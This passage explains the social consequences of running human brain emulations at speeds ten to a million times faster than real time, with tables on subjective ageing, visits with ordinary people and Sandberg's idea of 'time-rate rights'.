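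Hanson also suggests couples whose partners run at different speeds, as one way to deal with unequal demand for male and female workers. A partner running half as fast as the other would age ten subjective years while the other aged 20. At a ratio of 1,000, the faster partner would age 50 subjective years while the slower one aged 18 days.

At S = 1,000,000, company is harder to provide, because companions have to be within metres of each other to talk naturally. One answer is to choose someone who likes being alone. Some writers shut themselves away for months, and some hermits live alone for years. But few hermits go a decade without hearing a voice, and an emulation at this speed would experience a decade in just over five minutes of real time.

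### Slowing down for other people

An emulation can also slow to S = 1 whenever it wants to see ordinary people. Suppose it spends a share q of its subjective life with them. Each of those subjective hours takes a full hour of clock time, so over its whole life its average speedup can't be more than

1 / q

however fast it runs the rest of the time.

| Time with ordinary people | Highest possible average speedup |
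|---|---|
| Half of subjective life | 2 |
| One hour per subjective day | 24 |
| One hour per subjective week | 168 |
| One hour per subjective month | 730 |

An emulation that wants an ordinary family life therefore has to give up nearly all of its speed. If it runs at S = 1,000 and slows down for one dinner a month with an old friend, it waits 82 subjective years between dinners. To see the friend once a subjective week, it would have to visit every ten minutes of the friend's time.

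Slowing down also means falling behind companions who stay fast. During a three-hour dinner at S = 1, colleagues at S = 1,000 live through 125 days. The whole group could slow down together, but its work would stop during the dinner.

Relatives grow old in clock time, and an emulation can't recover the years it misses. *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2019) calls time a non-renewable resource. For a fast emulation, clock time with mortal people is scarce. If its mother has 20 years left, it can spend at most 20 clock years with her, even though it will experience 20,000 subjective years if it runs at S = 1,000 throughout.

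An emulation may not be able to choose its own speed, because whoever controls the computer sets it. In a talk reported by Gizmodo, Sandberg asked whether emulations should have "time-rate rights", including a right to live in real time so that they can take part in ordinary society. Without that right, an operator could cut a person off from their family by changing the speed at which they run.

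### Ten, a thousand and a million times faster

The table assumes that the emulation runs continuously and that the speedup is uniform.

| | S = 10 | S = 1,000 | S = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human traits at a given moment | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged, but only with surroundings that are equally fast |
| Clock time for a subjective century | 10 years | 5 weeks | 53 minutes |
| Human course of life | Normal for a few clock years | Normal for a few clock weeks | Normal for less than a clock hour |
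| Clock time between visits a subjective week apart | 17 hours | 10 minutes | 0.6 seconds |
| Sharing a life with ordinary people | Possible with frequent visits at S = 1 | Possible only by giving up most of the speed | Practically impossible |
| Company needed for a normal social life | A few fast companions would help | A fast community | A fast community packed into a small space |

An emulation at S = 10 could keep its old friends if it slowed down often, though it would age much faster than they did. At S = 1,000 it would need a new society, and after a few months of real time it would be older than any human has ever been.

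These problems come from long runs, so an emulation could avoid most of them by running fast only for short periods. An hour at S = 1,000 contains about six subjective weeks, but the person would be away from their family for only an hour of the family's time. At S = 1,000,000, the same six weeks would take 3.6 seconds.
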